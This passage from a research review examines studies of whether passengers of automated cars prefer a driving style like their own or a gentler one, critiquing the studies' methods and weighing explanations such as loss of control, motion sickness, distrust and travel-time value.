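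More seriously, comparing averages loses information about individuals. Craig and Nojoumian write that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving, but the averages cannot show this. If 40 per cent of respondents wanted a car that scored 0.25 lower than they did and the others wanted no change, the average difference would be 0.10, almost exactly what the survey found. Subtracting each person's two scores would show whether most people wanted a less aggressive car. It would also give a better test of smaller groups, such as the respondents who trusted self-driving cars, among whom the difference was not significant.

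The survey is also somewhat at odds with the 2017 experiment, in which most participants preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving. Craig and Nojoumian's respondents wanted a car to drive more gently than they said they drove themselves.

The two findings are compatible if the participants in 2017 identified the rides they liked as their own style. The survey respondents could not have done this, because they described their own driving without taking a ride. If self-image determined which rides people like, the survey should have found little or no difference between the two scores, so the difference it found counts somewhat against that explanation.

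Craig and Nojoumian's survey is not strong evidence of what people want, because answering a question about a ride is quite different from taking one. Respondents may have said that a self-driving car should keep to the speed limit because they think machines ought to obey the law, and might still become impatient when it did. Craig and Nojoumian also say their questions asked what people expect of the car, so some respondents may have been predicting how it would drive instead of saying what they would like. The two sets of matching questions also made the comparison rather obvious, and a person who had just admitted to speeding may have felt that she should ask for something better from the car.

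### Letting people set the style themselves

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive along a simulated motorway in a cabin on a moving platform. The participants then rode in an automated car on the motorway and adjusted its settings on a screen until they liked how it drove, feeling the effects as they did so. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left larger time gaps.

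This method avoids the problems of offering a few fixed options and asking hypothetical questions. But participants may not have chosen every feature of the ride. The published picture of the screen shows three settings: the time gap at which the car begins to overtake, its sideways acceleration, and the distance at which it moves back into the lane. Whatever the settings, an automated controller will usually hold its lane more steadily than a person and accelerate and brake more smoothly, so the larger gaps are better evidence of what people wanted than the smooth ride or the central lane position. To find out how much participants' choices shaped the ride, the researchers would need to compare the chosen settings with the full range the car could produce.

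Shah and colleagues also report that manual and automated driving had a negative cosine similarity for most participants. Cosine similarity measures whether two sets of numbers point in the same direction. They take this to mean that automated preferences were often "inversely related" to manual driving, which would imply that the fastest drivers tended to choose the slowest cars. A simpler explanation may be that most people wanted a car that drove more slowly than they did. If everyone chose a car that went 10 km/h slower than they did, the fastest drivers would still have the fastest cars. But if the researchers measured both kinds of drive against a common average, most manual speeds would be above it and most automated speeds below it, so the similarity would be negative.

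The sample was small, every participant drove manually first, and the paper reports no significance tests. Its results point in the same direction as those of the 2017 experiment but do not strongly confirm them.

### Tests on real roads

Vasile and colleagues studied this question on a motorway near Stuttgart. Their 42 participants worked for Mercedes-Benz, though not on driver assistance. Each drove normally on the first half of a 71-kilometre route, without being told about the measuring equipment in the boot. The researchers then asked them to drive back as they would want a car to drive if it needed no supervision.

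Vasile and colleagues scored each drive for speed and time gaps, with higher scores for more aggressive driving. The average was 0.38 when participants drove normally and 0.36 when they demonstrated the style they wanted, and the difference was not significant (p = .272). The results did not support the researchers' expectation that participants would want a more defensive style than their own.

The participants gave this evidence while they were still driving, so it supports copying the user less strongly than it seems to. They had their hands on the wheel, could see and control what came next, and could fall back on their ordinary habits at any moment. Most were also already fairly cautious. Of the 42, 25 had a defensive or very defensive style and only three had an aggressive or very aggressive one, so many of them had little room to demonstrate something gentler.

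The participants then travelled the same route in the passenger seat of a car that kept strictly to the speed limits. A safety driver supervised it and carried out some of the manoeuvres. The car's driving scored 0.18 on average, which was far more defensive than the driving they had demonstrated. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 named this car's style as the one they would want, or as one of several. Many people therefore accepted a much gentler ride than their own driving implied. This does not show that 26 people preferred it to their own driving, because it was the only automated ride they had experienced and they could select more than one answer.

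On the same drive, the 23 people whose own style was close to the car's gave it an average comfort rating of 2.26, on a scale from −3 to 3, while the 19 who drove more aggressively than the car gave it 1.83. This difference could mean that people prefer a car that drives as they do, and that the aggressive drivers wanted a faster one. But aggressive drivers may also be harder to please whatever the car does, and the drive couldn't separate these explanations because everyone rode with the same defensive style. The aggressive drivers still found the ride fairly comfortable, and passengers' perceived safety was unrelated to how far the car's style differed from their own.

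The significance of this result (p < .001) also depends on the pseudoreplication described in the previous section. The test statistic, U, counts the pairs in which a rating from one group is higher than a rating from the other. With one rating per person, U could not exceed 437 for groups of 23 and 19 people, but the paper reports 892,226.5. The researchers must have treated many hundreds of ratings from these 42 people as independent.

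A test-track study by Yusof and colleagues, which Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues review, also used real vehicle motion. Participants rode with an assertive style, a defensive style and one modelled on light rail. Both thrill-seekers and more cautious people found the defensive style more comfortable than the assertive one in a curve. The study grouped people by a questionnaire rather than by how they drove, so it is better evidence of which styles are comfortable than of whether people want their own.

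### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each group of participants had to compare with their own driving, and whether they could feel the car move.

| Study | Could passengers feel motion? | What people compared with their own style | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | No | An aggressive, a defensive and another participant's style | Gentler than own, on average |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Yes | Passive, lane-centring and sportive steering | Passive above own; own above sportive |
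| Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues | Yes | A slower and a faster car | Own above faster; no clear difference from slower |
| Griesche and colleagues | Yes | Four typical ways of overtaking | Own or similar, for most |
| Craig and Nojoumian | No ride | Any car they cared to describe | Gentler than own, on average |
| Shah and colleagues | Yes | An adjustable car | Gentler than own |
| Vasile and colleagues | Yes, on a real road | Their own demonstration, then one defensive ride | Demonstration like own; many also accepted the gentler ride |

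Much of the disagreement comes from which driving styles the studies compared. The two replay studies in moving simulators reached opposite main conclusions, but their results are fairly similar. In both, people preferred their own driving to the sportier alternative. Only Haselberger and colleagues found a gentler style that people clearly preferred to their own. Their passive car left more room for oncoming trucks, whereas the slower car in the other study passed close to parked vehicles, which can feel unsafe even at a defensive speed.

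The studies also tested different aspects of driving. Haselberger and colleagues replayed steering without the participant's choice of speed. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues included speed but no moving traffic, so nobody could object to a short time gap. Griesche and colleagues studied overtaking at a prescribed speed. A person may want to keep her own line through bends and her own timing when overtaking, but want more room behind the car ahead than she leaves when driving, so the findings could all be correct for the situations tested.

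The 2017 simulator did not move, which probably influenced its results. But the lack of motion cannot fully explain the preference for gentler driving, because participants also preferred gentler driving in two of the moving simulators. Steering noise could have lowered the ratings of any replay, but it cannot have affected the survey, because the survey did not involve a ride.

Differences between the samples may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Cautious drivers have less reason than fast drivers to want a car that drives more gently than they do, and older drivers may even want one that drives faster. Most samples were also small, so some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

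The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that people in general want an exact copy of their own driving. It also moderately supports a shift towards gentler driving, since studies using replays, a survey and an adjustable car all found this preference, and their methods have different weaknesses. The support is better for people who drive hard than for those who are already cautious. But a sizeable minority seem content with their own style, and Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues' results suggest that matching the individual has some value, at least compared with a car tuned to faster drivers. None of these studies establishes how much gentler a car should be. If the commuter keeps a one-second gap, they make it more likely that she would prefer a longer one as a passenger, but they don't show whether it should be a second and a half or two seconds.

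## Why people want to be driven more gently than they drive

The commuter is uneasy in an automated car at a time gap she finds comfortable when she drives, so the explanation must be something that changes when she becomes a passenger. She can no longer control the car, she does not know what it will do next, and she depends on a machine she may not trust. She can also read or answer messages, so she may have less reason to hurry.

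Each of these changes could make her want the car to drive differently from how she does, and several probably act together. A designer needs to know which matters most. If the commuter mainly dislikes surprises, the car could keep her one-second gap and warn her before it brakes. If she mainly distrusts the system, her wish for a longer gap may fade as she gets used to the system, and a car that learned her preference in the first week would soon be too slow for her.

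### Giving up control

Following another car closely is less frightening for the driver than for a passenger, because the driver knows she can brake as soon as she sees trouble. The passenger faces the same risk but can only hope that the driver has seen the trouble too. Part of the driver's confidence may be an illusion of control, an exaggerated belief in one's own influence over what happens, since a one-second gap leaves very little time to react no matter who is braking.

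In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers a video simulation of driving. They told half to imagine that they were driving and the other half to imagine that they were passengers. They measured preferred speed and following distance, willingness to overtake, and the smallest gap in traffic that people would accept. The people who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds than those who imagined being passengers. Unexpected jolts cannot explain this, because people were only watching a video, and neither can distrust of automation, because the experiment was not about automated cars.

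The other three measures, however, did not differ significantly, including following distance, which is what bothers the commuter. With 48 people in each group, the experiment had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation, so control may still affect following distance. But there is evidence of an effect only on speed, and it comes from people who imagined being passengers.

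People also differ in how much they like to be in control. Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that drivers with a high desire for control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps in traffic. These drivers presumably give up the most when a car takes over. If loss of control explains the preference for gentler rides, they should show the largest difference between how they drive and how they want to be driven. Hammond and Horswill studied them only as drivers, so their results cannot confirm this.

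An experiment on a test track points the other way. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) seated people in the passenger seat of a van and gave them gaming pedals. When a participant pressed a pedal, the driver heard beeps in an earphone and sped up or slowed down. The researchers asked participants for the highest speed at which they felt comfortable, and compared the answers with results from an earlier study by Tan, in which 117 passengers had no control over the speed and pressed a button if they felt uncomfortable.

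The people who controlled the speed chose to go slower. On the tighter of two curves, their median speed was 42.1 mph, while the speed at which half of Tan's observations were of discomfort was 50.2 mph. On the wider curve, the figures were 46.4 and 60.9 mph. Dow and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious because they felt responsible for their own safety, and that passengers may accept more risk when they think a trusted driver is in charge.

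The two studies used different vehicles and drivers, and Dow and colleagues' van had a faulty transmission that made it lurch at low speeds. Dow and colleagues also excluded three participants who held the accelerator fully down for at least one whole trial, which removed some of the people who wanted to go fastest. But a comparison within their experiment, using the same van and driver, gave a similar result. Of the 25 remaining participants, 18 on the tighter curve and seven on the wider one had been comfortable at a set speed as ordinary passengers but later chose a lower speed when they controlled the pedals. Nobody who had been uncomfortable at a set speed later chose a higher one.

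This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that passengers always want more caution. In the set-speed trials, pressing the brake made the driver stop the van and end the trial, so some participants may have put up with a speed they would not have chosen. The participants with pedals did not steer either, and they controlled speed only indirectly. They may have left a safety margin because they could not be sure how the driver would respond. Still, Dow and colleagues' results suggest that control can make people bolder, because they feel able to deal with danger, or more careful, because they feel responsible for it. It is uncertain which effect is stronger in an ordinary car.

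If people want gentler driving mainly because they have lost control, they should want the same extra caution from a human chauffeur as from an automated car. Giving them back some control should also reduce the extra caution they want. The commuter might accept a shorter time gap to the car ahead if she had a button that made her car drop back, even if she rarely pressed it.

### Motion that passengers do not expect

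A driver decides when to brake or turn, so she can tense her neck or lean into a bend beforehand. A passenger often notices a manoeuvre only when it begins, so the same braking may feel more abrupt to her.

Motion sickness is the clearest sign that being driven differs from driving. Drivers rarely suffer from it, but 46 per cent of passengers do, according to a figure cited in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* describes a widely used theory that people become sick when the motion they sense does not match the motion they expect. Drivers can predict the motion better because they cause it.

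In *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?*, Rolnick and Lubow (1991) exposed 22 pairs of people to nauseating rotation to separate the effect of control from several things that usually accompany it. One member of each pair controlled the rotation and head movements, and the other passively received exactly the same motion. Those in control reported significantly fewer symptoms and felt less unwell afterwards.

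Rolnick and Lubow matched the groups for how predictable the motion was, as well as for vision, head movement and activity. Control therefore helped even when the passive partner could predict the motion equally well in the ordinary sense, perhaps because a person who commands a movement also gets a precise internal forecast of how it will feel. A commuter who is warned that her car is about to brake may still not know exactly how hard or for how long. If so, warnings would help passengers without making them as comfortable as drivers.

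Evidence that advance warnings reduce motion sickness is mixed. *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings using anticipatory cues* reports an experiment with an hour of simulated wave motion. Among people who saw visual cues about the coming motion, 90 per cent lasted the hour without repeated moderate nausea, compared with 33 per cent of a control group. But 78 per cent also lasted the hour in a group whose visual cues did not show the coming motion, and the difference between the two cue groups was not significant (p = .85). Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the current motion, which a car passenger can already do by looking out of the window.

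The commuter would lose that benefit if she spent the trip looking at her phone. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* says that automated driving may make more people ill because they have less control and are less able to anticipate the car's motion, and that reading or working worsens the conflict between sight and balance. It cites an estimate that 6 to 10 per cent of American adults riding in fully automated vehicles would often, usually or always feel some motion sickness.

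These studies measured sickness, and a person can want a gentler ride without feeling sick. But they do show that the same motion can affect a passenger more than the person controlling it, which is the part of the explanation that most needed support. Unexpected motion could also explain why some passengers preferred a steady lane-centring car to a replay of their own steering.

Unexpected motion cannot explain all the evidence, though. The 2017 simulator did not move, and respondents to Craig and Nojoumian's survey did not take a ride, yet on average both groups wanted something gentler than their own driving. Unexpected motion also gives people little reason to object to a steady 120 km/h on a straight road, and should matter most for braking, turning and changing lanes. A longer time gap would help indirectly by letting the car respond more gradually when the one ahead slows down.

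If this explanation is correct, passengers who are warned before each manoeuvre should prefer a style closer to how they drive themselves, even though the car drives exactly as before. The effect should be larger for people who are not watching the road.

### Distrust of automated cars

The commuter has years of evidence that she can handle a one-second gap, but much less evidence about her new car. She may reasonably want it to leave more room in case its sensors or software fail.

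Craig and Nojoumian found some support for this in their survey. They asked respondents how far they trusted self-driving cars and, separately, artificial intelligence and autonomous technology in general. Respondents who were distrustful or neutral wanted a car that drove significantly less aggressively than they did. The p-value was .0006 for those neutral about self-driving cars and .00003 for those neutral about the wider technology. The difference was not significant among respondents who trusted or somewhat trusted either, and Craig and Nojoumian conclude that trusting people want a car that drives as they do.

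That conclusion does not follow, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. Suppose that 60 of the respondents trusted self-driving cars and that their scores varied as much as everyone else's. Craig and Nojoumian's test would then need a difference of about 0.06 to reach significance. If the people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one to drive 0.05 less aggressively than they did, which is half the average difference in the whole survey, the test would usually have missed it.

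To show that trust matters, they would have to test whether the difference between respondents' own driving style and the style they preferred in a self-driving car was smaller among trusting respondents than among the rest. They report no such test. A difference can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true difference is the same in both, especially if one group is larger.

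The order of the questions may have contributed too. Respondents said how much they trusted the technology before saying how the car should drive, and those who had just expressed distrust might have felt they ought to ask for a cautious car. People who trust the technology may also differ from others in age, experience or how they already drive. The survey gives a reason to take distrust seriously as an explanation, but it does not show that people who trust the car have no preference for gentler driving.

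An experiment could test this more directly by giving people many uneventful trips in an automated car. If they want more caution because they distrust the car, the driving style they choose should move towards their own as their trust grows. If some people still wanted a two-second gap after hundreds of these trips, distrust would be a difficult way to explain their preference.

### The same ride with a human driver

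Comparing rides with human and automated drivers can help to show whether passengers want a gentler ride because they distrust automation or because they have given up control, since they have no control in either case. Someone who wants a gentler ride only because she has given up control should want it from both drivers, whereas someone who wants it only because she distrusts automation should be happy for a competent human to drive harder.

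Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues (2020, *In the Passenger Seat*) gave 50 people two simulator rides with identical manoeuvres on the same track, one with a human driver and one fully automated. Participants rated the automated ride lower on every measure: perceived safety, comfort, enjoyment and how well they understood the driving. The 24 participants with higher trust in automation gave higher ratings for safety and comfort than the 26 with lower trust.

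Loss of control cannot explain the difference between the two rides, since the participants had no control in either. Unexpected motion could explain a little of it, because passengers can anticipate a lane change when they see a human driver glance at the mirror. But most likely, people judged the same driving less favourably when they thought a machine was responsible. A comparison of identical rides cannot show whether they also wanted the machine to drive more gently than the human.

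For that, researchers need to vary the driver and the driving style together, as Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019) did in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*. In their simulator, 24 students sat in the passenger seat for four motorway rides. The car drove itself every time, but in two of the rides an experimenter sat with his hands on the wheel and pretended to drive. At up to 130 km/h, the defensive car began to overtake 150 metres behind a slower vehicle and the sporty car 80 metres behind it. At full speed these distances correspond to time gaps of about 4.2 and 2.2 seconds. Participants rated their trust after each ride, with these average results:

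| Who seemed to be driving | Defensive ride | Sporty ride | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 5.69 | 4.18 | 1.51 |
| The automated system | 4.75 | 4.05 | 0.70 |

Participants trusted the driver more overall when they thought it was human, as Hartwich and colleagues also found. But driving style affected their trust about twice as much in those rides as in the automated ones. If people wanted gentle driving mainly because they distrusted machines, style should have mattered more in the automated rides. Skin conductance, which measures sweating and hence how tense or alert people are, was higher in the sporty rides but did not differ significantly between the supposedly human rides and the automated ones.

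The experiment therefore suggests that passengers like defensive driving whether a human or a machine is driving. This favours explanations based on being a passenger over those based on distrust of automation. But the ratings measured trust, and people may have marked down the sporty human driver for seeming reckless, a character flaw they would be less likely to see in a machine. Six of the 24 participants also noticed similarities between the human and automated rides by the end, so the pretence was not perfect.

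A more basic limitation is that neither experiment compared the rides with each participant's own recorded driving. A participant who preferred a defensive chauffeur may also drive defensively, in which case there is no difference between the two styles to explain. To measure that difference, researchers could repeat the 2017 replay experiment with an experimenter pretending to drive in half of the rides. If participants preferred a ride gentler than their own driving by about the same amount whether or not they thought a person was driving, distrust of automation could not be the main reason.

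### Less to gain from haste

The commuter can do little else while she is driving, so a faster trip gives her more time to use at home or at work. As a passenger, she can answer messages or watch the view, so she may mind less if she arrives a minute later. She could want a slower ride even if she felt safe and never noticed the braking.

In the formula for choosing a time gap, with *w*₁ as the weight on closeness and *w*₂ as the weight on delay, the gap with the highest score is

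√(*w*₁ / *w*₂)

If the commuter gives closeness and delay equal weight, the best gap is one second. It doubles to two if losing control makes her care four times as much about closeness, or if being able to use her time makes her care only a quarter as much about delay. Her choice of two seconds depends only on the ratio of the weights, so it cannot be used to tell which of them changed.

Caring less about saving time as a passenger could explain why people want a lower speed or fewer overtaking manoeuvres, but it does not explain well why they want more room behind the car ahead. On a 20-kilometre motorway trip, driving at 120 km/h instead of 110 saves about 55 seconds, while following one second closer saves only one second. It could still explain the larger gap for someone who follows closely when driving to stop others from cutting in, if she minds losing her place less as a passenger.

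Drivers may also choose a speed for reasons that have little to do with weighing the danger. McKenna and Horswill (2006), in *Risk taking from the participant's perspective*, point out that perceived risk is prominent in theories of health behaviour but that its role in risk taking is less clear. If drivers often speed because they are impatient, they may want to go slower as passengers, when they have something else to do.

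Simulator studies are not well suited to testing whether passengers prefer gentler driving because they can use the travel time. A participant has no appointment to get to and usually nothing to do on the way, so she gains little from haste whether she drives or rides. If the preference depended entirely on using travel time, it should have been weak in these studies. Participants may have imagined an ordinary trip when they rated the rides for everyday use, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole preference.

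A passenger might want a gentler ride while reading because reading makes travel time more useful or because it makes unexpected motion harder to bear. Comparing reading with listening to an audiobook would help distinguish these reasons, since she could still watch the road while listening. If she wanted a slower ride with the audiobook than with nothing to do, the more likely reason would be the value of her time, whereas if she wanted one only when reading, it would be her discomfort with the motion.

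Researchers could compare all four explanations by changing one feature of a trip at a time and measuring how far the style people prefer as passengers moves towards their own driving style. The table gives the main effect each explanation predicts.

| Change to the trip | Loss of control | Unexpected motion | Distrust of automation | Less to gain from haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human drives instead | No effect | Little effect | Moves towards own style | No effect |
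| The car warns before each manoeuvre | Little effect | Moves towards own style | Little effect | No effect |
| The passenger can make the car hold back | Moves towards own style | Little effect | Some effect | No effect |
| The passenger is running late | No effect | No effect | No effect | Moves towards own style |

Existing evidence does not single out one explanation. Distrust clearly makes automated rides less pleasant, but the simulator results make it doubtful that distrust is the main reason people want gentle driving. Loss of control has some experimental support as a reason for wanting lower speeds, but there is also some evidence against it. Unexpected motion is a convincing explanation for wanting smoother braking and steering, but a less convincing one for wanting lower speeds. Caring less about arriving quickly is a plausible reason for wanting lower speeds, but it has the least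 direct support. The commuter may well have different reasons for wanting a lower speed, a longer gap and softer braking.

### Why people misjudge their own driving

Why so many participants in 2017 failed to identify their own driving is a separate question, because they could have known exactly how they drove and wanted a gentler ride, or misjudged their driving and still wanted the car to copy it exactly.

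People tend to think well of their own driving. In the best-known study, *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare themselves with the other participants. For the question about safety, each group sat together in a room and every student estimated where they would rank in the group, from least to most safe, according to the website Science Serving Society. In the American group 88 per cent placed themselves above the median, as did 77 per cent of the Swedish group, although only half of any group can be above it.

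Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated Svenson's study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On the scale closest to Svenson's, 93 per cent rated themselves safer than the median driver and 91 per cent more skilful. The answers varied somewhat with the scale, and the figure for skill fell to 78 per cent when the researchers added an option for exactly average.

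Some critics argue that results like these do not show overconfidence. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013) points out that a small number of drivers have most of the crashes. If nine drivers have no crashes and a tenth has one, the average is 0.1 and nine of the ten are safer than average. In real data sets, about 70 to 90 per cent of drivers were safer than average in this sense. This is a good answer to the claim that most drivers cannot be better than the mean. It does not apply to Svenson or to Koppel and colleagues, who asked people for their rank, because no more than half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven the crashes are.

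Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, make an objection that does apply to ranks. They argue that most people can rationally place themselves in the better half if they have only limited evidence about their ability. Among 100 new drivers, for example, 50 might be careful and have a 10 per cent chance of crashing in their first few years, while the other 50 are careless and have a 40 per cent chance. After those years, 45 careful and 30 careless drivers would have clean records. Each of these 75 would have a 60 per cent chance of being careful, so all 75 could reasonably say that they are probably in the better half, even though 30 of them are not.

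Limited evidence alone would not easily produce answers as favourable as those in Koppel and colleagues' survey. Suppose that people place themselves in the safest 30 per cent only if they think they have at least an even chance of belonging there. If their beliefs are reasonable, at least half of those who do so should be right on average. Since only 30 per cent of drivers can be in that group, no more than 60 per cent could reasonably claim to be. In the survey, about 71 per cent did so on the scale closest to Svenson's. This does not prove overconfidence, because the sample may really have been safer than other drivers in their states, and some people may have used a different rule for answering.

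Knowing how safely you drive compared with others is also different from knowing your own driving style. The commuter can be right that she is safer than most drivers and still not know that she follows the car ahead by only one second. To find out whether people know their own style, researchers have to compare people's descriptions of their driving with measurements of it. West and colleagues found moderate correlations between self-reports and observers' ratings, which suggest that people know roughly how fast they drive compared with others but know less about how carefully they drive.

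Even a high correlation would not show that drivers describe their following gaps accurately, since every driver could overestimate her gap by the same half second. A car that follows a user's description needs an accurate figure for the gap.

Such errors are easy to explain even if people do not flatter themselves. Driving is largely habitual, and the commuter normally knows her own driving from doing it. In a replay, she has to recognise it from its outward effects. Self-flattery may then influence her guesses about what she does not know.

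None of this explains why she wants more room as a passenger. She keeps a one-second gap when she drives, believes she keeps a second and a half, and wants two seconds when the car drives. If her dashboard displayed the true gap for a month, she might learn that she keeps one second, but that would give her no reason to feel more comfortable when the car did the same. Misjudgement could make her prefer gentler driving only if she wanted the car to drive as she thinks she does, and even then it would explain a gap of only a second and a half.

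However, people who misjudge their own driving may not notice that they want the car to drive differently from how they do. If an engineer asks the commuter whether the car should drive as she does, she may sincerely say yes, because she thinks she leaves more room than she does.

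## How the preference varies with person, situation and experience

People vary so much in how they want to be driven that an engineer cannot rely on the average preference for gentler driving to suit a particular passenger. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 French-speaking drivers how fast they would drive in various situations and how fast they would want an automated car to drive them. On a clear motorway with little traffic, they wanted the car to go about 2.6 km/h slower than they would, on average, but the standard deviation of this difference was 10.3 km/h. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 40 per cent of respondents would have wanted the car to go faster than they drive themselves.

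Preferences can vary between people, between situations and over time. The commuter might want a gap of two seconds on a dry morning and three in heavy rain, but after a year of uneventful trips she might want only a second and a half. A colleague who drives exactly as she does might be happy with one second from the start. A setting that each chose once, when buying the car, would account only for the difference between them.

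### "Comfortable" and "like me" are different judgements

In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 24 participants, aged 20 to 49, ride in a moving simulator along five miles of country and village roads. Participants rated how comfortable the car's driving was on one day and how natural it was on the other, giving a number from −5 to +5 at each of 24 beeps. The researchers defined natural driving as "a driving style that is closest to your own driving", so the naturalness ratings measure how close each ride came to a participant's perception of their own style.

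Participants experienced three driving styles. The defensive and aggressive styles were recordings of two real drivers who scored low and high, respectively, on sensation seeking, a personality trait reflecting appetite for risk and excitement. The third style came from a neural network trained on ten other people's driving. The network's car kept to speeds similar to the defensive driver's but changed speed more often and more sharply, and participants found it less comfortable and less natural. The car did not drive like a person despite the network's training on human driving, though the researchers admit that they had little training data and used a simple controller.

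Of the two human styles, participants rated the defensive one higher than the aggressive one, especially for comfort. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as great for the defensive ride as for the aggressive one, and the odds of a higher naturalness rating were about twice as great. On straight country roads, people found the two rides about equally natural but still found the defensive one more comfortable.

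The contrast was greatest among the 11 participants with the highest scores for sensation seeking. Their odds of giving a higher comfort rating were 4.5 times as great for the defensive ride as for the aggressive one, but they rated the two about equally natural. (The paper's abstract says that high sensation seekers found the aggressive style more natural, which can be true only in comparison with the other participants.) A carmaker that asked these 11 people only which car drove like them would not have learned that they found the defensive one more comfortable.

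The evidence that comfort and naturalness differ is stronger than the evidence that sensation seekers differ from other people. Rough tests based on the published standard errors give a p-value of about .03 for the difference between the comfort and naturalness results across all 24 participants, and about .26 for the difference between the two personality groups' naturalness ratings. Each human style also came from a single driver, so participants may have been reacting to that driver's quirks.

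In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, most people preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving. The timing of the questions may partly explain the difference. Basu and colleagues asked for both judgements after the same rides, so participants could easily give matching answers, whereas Peng and colleagues asked for them about a week apart.

### Who wants a faster car

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, tested whether people who drive aggressively want a car that does the same. They gave 89 people a questionnaire about aggressive driving, left out those with moderate scores, and recruited 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers. Each participant experienced only one of two automated cars, on an ordinary monitor. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph where the limit was 45, and the defensive one averaged 45.

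On a scale from 0 to 8, the defensive drivers rated their comfort at an average of 6.6 in the defensive car and 4.0 in the aggressive one. The aggressive drivers averaged 5.8 in the defensive car and 6.5 in the aggressive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with eight people in each car. They felt equally safe in both. Ma and Zhang conclude that people trust and accept a car more when its style matches theirs. The results support this for defensive drivers, but aggressive drivers may have no preference.

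Other studies found that even people with a taste for risk were more comfortable with defensive driving. These people were Peng and colleagues' high sensation seekers and the thrill-seekers in Yusof and colleagues' test-track study. Passengers in both studies felt the car move, whereas Ma and Zhang's participants only saw hard braking on a monitor. The studies also grouped people differently. Ma and Zhang's questionnaire covered habits such as overtaking slow drivers on the inside, which someone who seeks thrills does not necessarily do.

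A person's own driving can still help predict how they want an automated car to drive. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), 20 people chose a comfortable speed for driving themselves (99.0 km/h on average) and for partly automated driving (95.7 km/h). The two speeds had a correlation of .89, so people who drove faster also tended to want the car to go faster. The paper reports no significant difference between the averages (t = 0.55), but this is inconsistent with its standard errors and correlation, which imply a t of about 4.4.

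How closely a car matches a passenger's driving style is a much weaker predictor of her comfort at a particular moment of a ride. Vasile and colleagues found a correlation of only .09 between participants' comfort ratings and how closely the car's style matched their own on the motorway near Stuttgart. The 26 people who said they would want the car's style also rated the car more human-like than the other 16 did (4.35 against 3.80 out of five) and found its decisions easier to understand. These impressions may have made them like the style, or they may have enjoyed the ride and so rated the car higher on everything else.

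Age doesn't reliably predict which driving style people prefer either. Hartwich and colleagues' older participants preferred a faster style than their own. But in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride through Delft and concluded that cars should drive smoothly and cautiously. Hidden human drivers had driven all of them gently, so none could compare the ride with a brisker one.

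Trust seems to explain more. Delmas and colleagues carried out the test that was missing from Craig and Nojoumian's survey, and found that the difference between the speed people want from the car and their own depends on how far they trust automated cars:

difference in km/h = −9.83 + (2.01 × trust)

The trust scale runs from 1 to 5. The formula predicts that people with the lowest trust want the car to drive 7.8 km/h slower than they drive themselves. The predicted difference is 3.8 km/h in the middle of the scale and almost zero at the top.

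This makes distrust a more convincing explanation for the speeds people ask for in a questionnaire than for the rides they took in simulators. But respondents rated their trust after answering all the questions about speed, so someone who had just asked for a slow car may have concluded that they did not trust it much. Trust also accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation between people, so two people who trust the car equally can still want quite different speeds.

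A small simulator study, *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), found similar results for discomfort. Its 28 participants pressed a lever whenever an automated ride made them uncomfortable. Those who trusted automation more beforehand reported less discomfort, with correlations between −.24 and −.53 across four rides. Discomfort correlated more weakly with how people described their own driving style, between −.03 and −.28. However, the researchers tested seven personal characteristics on each of the four rides, and only three of the 28 correlations were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance.

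### Weather, traffic and manoeuvres

Delmas and colleagues described the road, weather and traffic for each imaginary journey and asked respondents for two speeds. They said that neither the respondent nor the car would be fined for speeding. The table gives the average speeds in km/h.

| Road | Weather | Own driving | Preferred for the car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Clear | 128.45 | 125.22 | 3.23 |
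| Motorway | Very rainy | 107.22 | 103.54 | 3.68 |
| Secondary road | Clear | 82.69 | 80.09 | 2.60 |
| Secondary road | Very rainy | 75.32 | 72.35 | 2.97 |
| Town | Clear | 48.72 | 45.71 | 3.01 |
| Town | Very rainy | 43.69 | 40.71 | 2.98 |

On the motorway, heavy rain lowered both people's own speed and the speed they wanted from the car by more than 21 km/h, and the difference between the two barely changed. Heavier traffic lowered them by 6.2 and 7.3 km/h respectively. A car that always drove at one speed for each user would therefore be far from the speed they wanted whenever the weather changed, but one that drove about 3 km/h slower than its user would in the same conditions would match the average preference on every road. Reducing the user's speed by a fixed percentage would not work as well, because 3 km/h is about 2.5 per cent of people's own speed on a clear motorway and more than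 6 per cent in town.

The method may have made the difference look more regular than it is. Respondents entered both speeds for the same scenario, one after the other, and may have just added a few km/h to their first answer. They also only imagined the rain, and a passenger who loses sight of the car ahead in spray may want to slow down much more than she would say in a questionnaire.

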